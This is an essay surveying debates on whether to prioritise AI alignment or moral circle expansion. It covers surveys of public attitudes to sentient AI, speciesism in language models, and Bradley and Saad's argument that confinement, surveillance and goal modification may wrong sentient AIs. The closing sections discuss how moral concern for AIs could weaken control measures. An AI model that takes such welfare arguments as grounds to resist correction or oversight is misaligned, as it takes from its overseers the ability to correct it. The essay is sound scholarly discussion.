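One commenter argued that anyone with strong moral views could borrow Anthis's argument about value lock-in. A Christian might want to keep the universe from filling with sinners, a libertarian might want to protect property rights, and a nationalist might want everyone to respect the flag. The commenter feared that they would all spend heavily on propaganda and largely cancel one another out. People who want the moral circle to include fetuses and people who support abortion rights might both do better to fund malaria nets instead. Preventing extinction seemed different to the commenter, who could not say exactly why.

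Anthis accepted that moral circle expansion competes with other people's values more than extinction prevention does. But he thought it mainly competes with advocacy for a different moral circle, which is a much smaller field than advocacy in general. He added that cooperation matters most where people can coordinate, as when Democrats and Republicans both agree not to donate to their parties' campaigns.

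In the post, he had also argued that few people hold a small moral circle as a deep value. Nobody had ever told him, "But I like to keep my moral circle small!" Alignment also has opponents, including people who think an aligned AI would create a worse future than an unaligned one.

This defence works better for some beings than for others. Anthis admitted that Americans who are happy to include vertebrates would be more opposed to including insects, and even more opposed to including simple computer programs. He expected strong agreement with a general appeal on behalf of all sentient beings, but people can agree with such an appeal without giving anything up. A company that profits from software that suffers would have a good reason to fight a ban on it.

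Another commenter observed that none of the rival movements was trying to influence AI researchers in 2018, which gave moral circle expansion an advantage. That advantage may not last. Some people now worry that if animal advocates lobby AI companies to train models to care about animals, every other interest group will lobby for its own cause, and many of those groups have more power and less altruistic aims.

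### Align first, choose values later

Another argument is that it makes sense to work on alignment now and values later. A misaligned AI could ignore a wide moral circle as easily as a narrow one, whereas people who had safely built an aligned AI might have plenty of time to improve their values.

Anthis agreed that alignment was urgent but thought the risk of value lock-in made work on values similarly urgent. Even if designers let an AI's values change, they might prevent other people's opinions from influencing those values. He also saw no reliable way to make future people do the postponed work of expanding the moral circle, because they cannot agree today to do it in return for help with alignment.

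His impression in 2018 was that the AI safety community wanted to avoid locking in an AI's values. *I used to think aligned ASI would be good*, a 2026 post about superintelligent AI, argues that current methods do lock values in, because companies use human feedback and written constitutions to train particular values into their models. An AI that lets its owners change its goals would avoid this problem, but bad actors could misuse it, and the post offers no way to avoid both dangers. The advice to leave values until later is sound only if the first very powerful AIs remain open to correction and the people who control them are willing to reconsider.

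If advanced AI is coming soon, both kinds of work become more urgent. Anthis added that if it is coming so soon that alignment will probably fail, alignment work becomes less tractable, while moral circle expansion might still improve the outcome somewhat. A simple calculation suggests a problem with this. Let p be the probability that alignment succeeds, and q the probability that an aligned AI gives proper weight to all sentient beings. The probability of getting both is

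p × q

Adding one percentage point to q increases this product by 0.01p, so work on values achieves little when p is small. Anthis's claim therefore requires the moral circle to also affect unaligned or partly aligned AIs. The critic who wrote about gains from trade thought that likely failures, such as an AI developing goals that nobody gave it, would not depend on how wide its makers' moral circle was. If so, short timelines weaken the case for moral circle expansion too.

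### Aligning AI to animal welfare

In 2018 the main choice was between technical alignment research and changing society's values. By 2026 some animal advocates were working on a more direct option: making AI systems give appropriate weight to animals. Anima International describes this work as partly technical, instilling the right values and behaviour, and partly political, convincing AI companies to spend resources on it. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic already tells the model to consider the welfare of animals and all sentient beings.

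Animal advocates disagree about many things, including whether some farmed animals have lives worth living and how far people should intervene in nature. Anima International therefore suggests looking for "minimum viable values", the smallest set that would reliably lead to a good future for animals. One candidate is to extend compassion and fairness to every being capable of suffering or autonomy, whatever it is made of. Advocates for animals and for digital minds could promote this together, and AI companies might accept it more readily than a demand specifically about animals. Anima International also suggests training AIs on practical cases, such as a purchasing agent that chooses higher-welfare eggs at a reasonable extra cost. Nobody knows whether an AI trained this way would handle much harder questions well, such as whether to end predation.

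Dickens (2026), in *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general*, tried to compare this work with ordinary alignment research. The model assigns alignment a 12% chance of success and an aligned AI a 70% chance of being good for animals without special effort. Work on animals' behalf would then matter in only 3.6% of futures (12% × 30%), which quantifies Lewis's complaint that such work would seldom make a difference.

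Even so, Dickens estimated that a dollar spent on aligning AI to animals does 2.7 times as much good for animals as a dollar spent on general alignment, with a 90% interval from 0.34 to 7.9. The advantage comes largely from his assumptions that the animal problem is three to thirty times cheaper to solve and that early spending attracts more people to the field. Without the second assumption, general alignment is 1.5 times as good for animals. Dickens considers the choice close, and his comparison leaves out alignment's effects on humans.

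Someone who shares Anthis's views would change some of the inputs. Dickens assumed that an aligned AI that was bad for animals would do only 1–10% as much harm as a good one would do good. Anthis thinks suffering could be far more intense than happiness, and Dickens accepts that a figure thousands of times higher would be reasonable. Such a figure would strongly favour work on animals. The 70% figure also rests partly on the idea that an aligned AI would use the whole Earth, eliminating wild animals and their suffering. That would not help digital minds, which the model does not directly consider.

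In the comments, Dickens also argued that most alignment research is about how to give an AI any goal without catastrophic side effects. Choosing the goal is technically easier but socially hard, because many people will not want an AI that cares about animals. This is a good argument for alignment research, since the same techniques could work for an AI that cares only about humans or one that cares about every sentient being. It also leaves the choice between those two AIs to politics and persuasion, where Anthis wanted more people to work.

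Whether advocates should try to persuade AI companies or the public depends partly on how concentrated the industry becomes. Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* describes a future in which freely available models stay about eight months behind the best private ones and people customise them to fit their own values. In that future, persuading a few companies would achieve relatively little, and ordinary users' moral circles would matter a great deal. If a few companies pull further ahead, the values they choose will have more influence, and the case for Lewis's advice to focus on the people who build AI will be stronger.

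## Sentience Institute's evidence on whether aligned AI would exclude animals and digital minds

An AI takes its values from humans, whether from a few companies or from millions of users, and humans have a poor record of treating beings unlike themselves. An AI that served humans faithfully might therefore treat other beings much as humans do now. In his 2022 essay, Anthis thought the outcome would depend on whose values went into the AI and how far those starting values determined the result.

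The hypothesis has four steps:

1. Developers build an AI to satisfy human preferences, which it learns from what people say and do.
2. Most people give animals and digital minds much less weight than humans.
3. The AI learns this weighting accurately, along with everything else that people want.
4. Nothing corrects the weighting later, such as a reflection process or a decision by the developers to give nonhumans more weight.

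Russell's proposal in *Human Compatible* is a good example because it is explicit about whose preferences count. His machines would start out uncertain about what humans prefer and learn mainly from human behaviour. The uncertainty is meant to make them safer, since a machine that might have misunderstood people has a reason to ask permission and to let them switch it off. Such a machine would look after hens if people wanted them to live well, but the hens' suffering would not by itself give it a reason to act.

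Suppose that an action would benefit humans by H and harm animals by A, and that humans give an animal's interests w times the weight of their own. An AI that has learned human preferences perfectly will go ahead whenever

H > wA

If w is 1, the AI stops as soon as the harm exceeds the benefit, but if w is 0.01, it continues until the harm is a hundred times the benefit.

w is hard to determine, even for animals, because the same behaviour supports different readings. Anthis listed factory farming as evidence both for and against the view that people tend to want good things. The suffering is arguably unintentional, since it is a side effect of people wanting cheap food, but also arguably intentional, since people could end it and choose not to. An AI that learned from behaviour would have to pick a reading. If it treated the suffering as unintentional, it might serve people best by giving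 them the same food without using animals, but it would have little reason to do so if it treated the suffering as intentional.

### Public attitudes to sentient AI

For digital minds there is not yet much behaviour to study, so Sentience Institute has mostly surveyed people's opinions. Its main instrument is the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), which it has run with nationally representative samples of American adults since 2021. In the first wave, which had 1,232 respondents, 74.9% agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect, but only about 48% agreed that they deserve to be included in the moral circle (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*).

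A report with the same title (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) covers 1,169 adults surveyed in April and May 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In that wave, 71.1% agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect, 57.4% supported developing welfare standards to protect them, and 38% supported legal rights. Support fell as the protection became more concrete. These percentages count "somewhat agree" as agreement and exclude "no opinion" answers, so they probably make support look firmer than it is.

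Pauketat later wrote that moral concern for AI welfare increased significantly between 2021 and 2023. The detailed results are more mixed. Only nine of 93 comparisons showed a significant change, including concern for animal-like companion robots and the feeling of being threatened by AI. Agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect fell by almost four points, but not significantly.

The AIMS results appear to count against the inheritance hypothesis for digital minds. If most people want welfare standards for sentient AIs, an AI that accurately learned their preferences would favour such standards too. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, in *Digital Minds*, also cite a less encouraging survey by Martínez and Winter (2021), in which only about a third of American adults accepted or leaned towards the view that sentient AI systems should be legal persons. The two results are compatible, since legal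 personhood involves much more than respect.

The questions also assume that the AI is sentient, but in practice people will disagree about whether it is. In the 2024 wave, 17% of respondents believed that sentient AIs already existed, 45% believed they did not, and 38% were unsure. A person could want to protect sentient AIs and never recognise one. An advanced AI might be much better than people at telling which systems can suffer, and if it acted on the preference to protect sentient beings, it might protect minds that its makers had overlooked. This is a serious argument against inheritance, but it gives little reason to expect better treatment of farmed animals. Most people already accept that pigs and hens can feel pain, so the AI would have no factual mistake to correct.

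Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, reported the 2024 wave, for which the institute surveyed 1,099 people in November and December. Support for banning the development of sentient AI had risen to 66%, from 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023. The institute counts support for such a ban as a form of moral consideration. That is questionable, because in its own 2021 data, people who were more cautious about AI development tended to be less concerned about future sentient AIs. Some supporters of a ban may want to spare digital minds from suffering, but others may be afraid of them.

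Under the inheritance hypothesis, an AI that acted on this preference would avoid creating sentient minds that could be mistreated, whatever the motive behind the preference. But few people have yet had any reason to want sentient AI, and the preference might not last once useful sentient products exist.

Pauketat and colleagues also gave the 2024 survey to 1,510 people on Prolific, a website researchers use to recruit participants. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the items. The Prolific users expressed less moral concern for AI, and only 57% of them supported the ban. Differences in age, politics, income and similar traits explained just 4.3% of the gap in moral concern, so researchers could not easily correct for it. The institute's experiments also recruited through Prolific, so they may understate the public's concern.

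### Which digital minds people would protect

The surveys ask mainly about sentient AIs as a group. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) examined which features of an AI lead people to care about it. The study used a conjoint experiment, a market research method that varies many features at once to estimate how much each one matters. Each of 1,163 American participants saw 13 pairs of artificial beings, described by seven of eleven possible features at randomly chosen levels, and said which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm.

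The table shows, in percentage points, how much each feature changed the chance that participants chose a being. Unless otherwise noted, it compares having the feature "to a great extent" with not having it at all.

| Feature of the AI | Effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | +23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | +22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | +18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | +17.6 |
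| Human-like body (compared with no body) | +15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | +12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | +11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | +10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | +9.1 |
| Intelligent (great extent compared with somewhat) | +8.4 |
| Robot-like body (compared with no body) | +6.6 |
| Used in scientific experiments (compared with companionship) | −8.2 |
| Works for a business (compared with companionship) | −9.9 |
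| Used for entertainment (compared with companionship) | −11.5 |

Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as threatening and so give them the most concern only when the AIs show good intentions. Avoiding damage, perhaps the closest thing on the list to a sign of pain, had about half the effect of acting on moral judgments.

These results support the inheritance hypothesis for the minds Anthis worries about most. His asteroid-mining program has no body, no emotional expressions and no occasion to cooperate with anyone, so it would do badly on nearly every row of the table. The last three rows also show that participants cared least about AIs in the kinds of roles where he expects the worst treatment.

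However, the experiment measures only relative concern. Participants had to choose one being from each pair, so the data can't distinguish someone who thought it very wrong to harm either from someone who thought neither mattered. Ladak and colleagues also point out that hypothetical choices often fail to predict behaviour, as when people say they value privacy and then give it away online.

They deliberately described what the AIs did without saying that the AIs felt anything. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2026, first released in December 2025), Pauketat, Shank and colleagues instead told some participants outright that Corion, a fictional AI office assistant, was sentient. In one experiment, 256 people read either that Corion had felt intense pleasure at a cool breeze or that it had felt nothing. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for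 a mistake and made it work overtime while the other workers stopped for the day.

People who read that Corion was sentient rated its sentience at 69 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 6 for those who did not. Their ratings of Corion's mind in general were also higher by 2.1 standard deviations, which is a huge effect. But their agreement that considerations of fairness apply to AIs was higher by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Their support for treating AIs well was higher by a similar amount, which narrowly missed statistical significance. They also saw AI as somewhat more harmful.

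If people excluded beings mainly because they didn't realise those beings could feel, one would expect learning about sentience to make a bigger difference to moral concern. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the moral questions were about robots and AIs in general. Someone might think that Corion deserves better treatment without changing their mind about other AIs.

In a matching experiment with 254 people, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues described Corion as autonomous or not autonomous. Autonomy increased moral concern by 0.44 standard deviations for good treatment and 0.33 for fairness, which was more than sentience had. But from all four of the paper's main experiments, with 2,702 participants, they conclude that sentience increases moral consideration more than autonomy does, while autonomy makes people feel more threatened. Two of those experiments were larger and varied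 autonomy and sentience together. I am more confident that both features matter than I am about which matters more.

### From attitudes to treatment

All of this evidence concerns what Americans say about mostly hypothetical AIs. It cannot show how people would treat a sentient AI that was useful to them, and predicting what an aligned AI would do would require a further inference.

The treatment of animals is the best available guide to how far stated concern leads to protection, and it suggests that concern is often not enough. Mogensen and colleagues point out that factory farming emerged even though people saw animals as worthy of moral concern, and they suggest that convenience, cost, opacity and wilful blindness could lead to similar treatment of digital minds. In the institute's representative 2024 sample, 90% of respondents called themselves meat-eaters and about 3% called themselves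 vegetarian or vegan. The 2023 AIMS report warned of a similar outcome for AIs, in which people acknowledge that AIs are sentient and have interests but never give them the legal and social protection they need.

Much therefore depends on whether the AI learns from what the institute calls people's attitudinal moral circle or from their behavioural one. An AI that learned from surveys would conclude that people care about animals and would care about sentient AIs, while one that learned from supermarket receipts would conclude that they care very little. Russell's emphasis on behaviour makes the second conclusion more likely, although he recognised that people often fail to act on their real preferences and that a machine would have to allow for this.

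The gap between people's attitudes toward animals and what they eat can also be read hopefully. If people eat factory-farmed meat mainly because the alternatives are more expensive or less tasty, an AI that removed those obstacles could let them eat what they enjoy without acting against their attitudes. Like gains from trade, this would work only where protecting nonhumans requires little sacrifice from people.

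### Animals in today's language models

Language models offer a more direct test, because they already learn from human writing and feedback. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) examined whether models recognise speciesism (discrimination based on species), how they judge it morally, and whether it appears in their own writing. The models were good at recognising speciesist content but often treated it as morally acceptable, especially when it involved farmed animals.

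This is the strongest evidence so far that models inherit human attitudes toward animals. The models could identify the prejudice they went on to accept, so ignorance does not explain the failure. They were also harder on farmed animals in particular, which would make sense if they had absorbed the attitudes of a meat-eating society but has no obvious explanation if they discounted animals for their limited abilities. *Speciesism in AI* similarly concludes that the bias probably reflects the values and blind spots of the societies whose writing the models learn from.

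The study does not prove where the bias came from, however. Researchers would have to change the training data or the feedback and see whether the bias changed too. The study also dates from August 2025, and developers have replaced their leading models several times since. A model's moral opinions are also only a rough guide to what it would do as an agent running a farm or buying a company's food.

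Developers can also deliberately keep an AI from inheriting current human attitudes. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to show more concern for animals and other sentient beings than an average of current human preferences would. This counts against the idea that an aligned AI must copy the public's moral circle. It is weaker evidence about behaviour, since a company can fail to train in a principle it has written down, or the trained principle can give way when a user wants something else. The most useful comparison would be between otherwise similar models trained with and without such a principle, on cases where helping the user conflicts with sparing animals.

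### The case for adding animals deliberately

Moret, whose proposal to include every sentient being was discussed earlier, makes a much more modest argument with Tse, Peter Singer and other colleagues in *AI Alignment*. They observe that most alignment proposals aim to make AI follow human intentions, preferences or values, and largely disregard nonhuman animals, who make up the vast majority of the beings that matter morally. They argue that systems aligned in this way pose significant risks to animals in both the near and the long term.

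Tse, Moret and colleagues start from the premise that people should prevent harm to animals when they can do so without significant sacrifice. They argue that, if this is right, developers have strong moral reasons to give AI systems at least a basic level of concern for animal welfare. They also describe how developers could do this and recommend policies for companies and governments.

The premise is weak enough that many meat-eaters could accept it, which makes the argument hard to dismiss. But the proposal makes an exception for significant costs, and ending factory farming would cost farmers and consumers a lot, at least at first. An AI with only basic concern might therefore choose higher-welfare eggs when the price was similar and otherwise leave the industry alone. In the earlier inequality, the proposal raises w above zero but leaves it far below 1. That could still prevent a great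 deal of harm, since an AI with a w of zero would accept any amount of animal suffering for the smallest human benefit.

### When the aligned AI is itself a victim

Apart from what an aligned AI might do to others, aligning it may wrong the AI itself. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that if people create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to align them without mistreating them. Bradley and Saad count an AI as meriting consideration if, given the evidence, there is a non-negligible probability that it has interests that matter in their own right.

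Their main example is Emma, an imaginary computer emulation of a human brain that a company builds in 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers. At first Emma barely functions. After the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic, and she needs about another million years of trial and error before she can think coherently. The company keeps her in a secure virtual environment for safety testing. Confinement, surveillance and changes to an AI's goals are ordinary alignment techniques, but most people would think it monstrous to do these things to a human without consent.

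Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs that developers could easily commit in this way, including wrongful destruction, systematic deception and the infliction of suffering. They think the same challenges apply to advanced successors of today's language models. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating such systems, and that developers should delay until they have resolved the ethical problems. They do not claim that ethical alignment is impossible, and Emma's story is not a forecast of how a typical AI will be treated.

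A critic could reply that what would distress a human need not distress an AI. Developers might build one that enjoys being tested and wants above all to help. Mogensen and colleagues are troubled by the related case of digital minds that serve people willingly, but they admit it is hard to explain why creating beings who are truly happy to serve would be wrong. The reply is weaker in Emma's case because her mind is modelled on human ones.

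The argument makes the relationship between the two causes more complicated than Anthis's 2018 comparison suggested. If AI developers had a wider moral circle, they might refuse to use some techniques that keep AI under control. Mogensen and colleagues acknowledge that extending moral consideration to the most advanced systems could make them harder to keep safe, and so increase the risk of catastrophe. They add that it could also strengthen the case for developing such systems slowly. The 66% of Americans who favour a ban on sentient AI might well support slower development, whatever their reasons.
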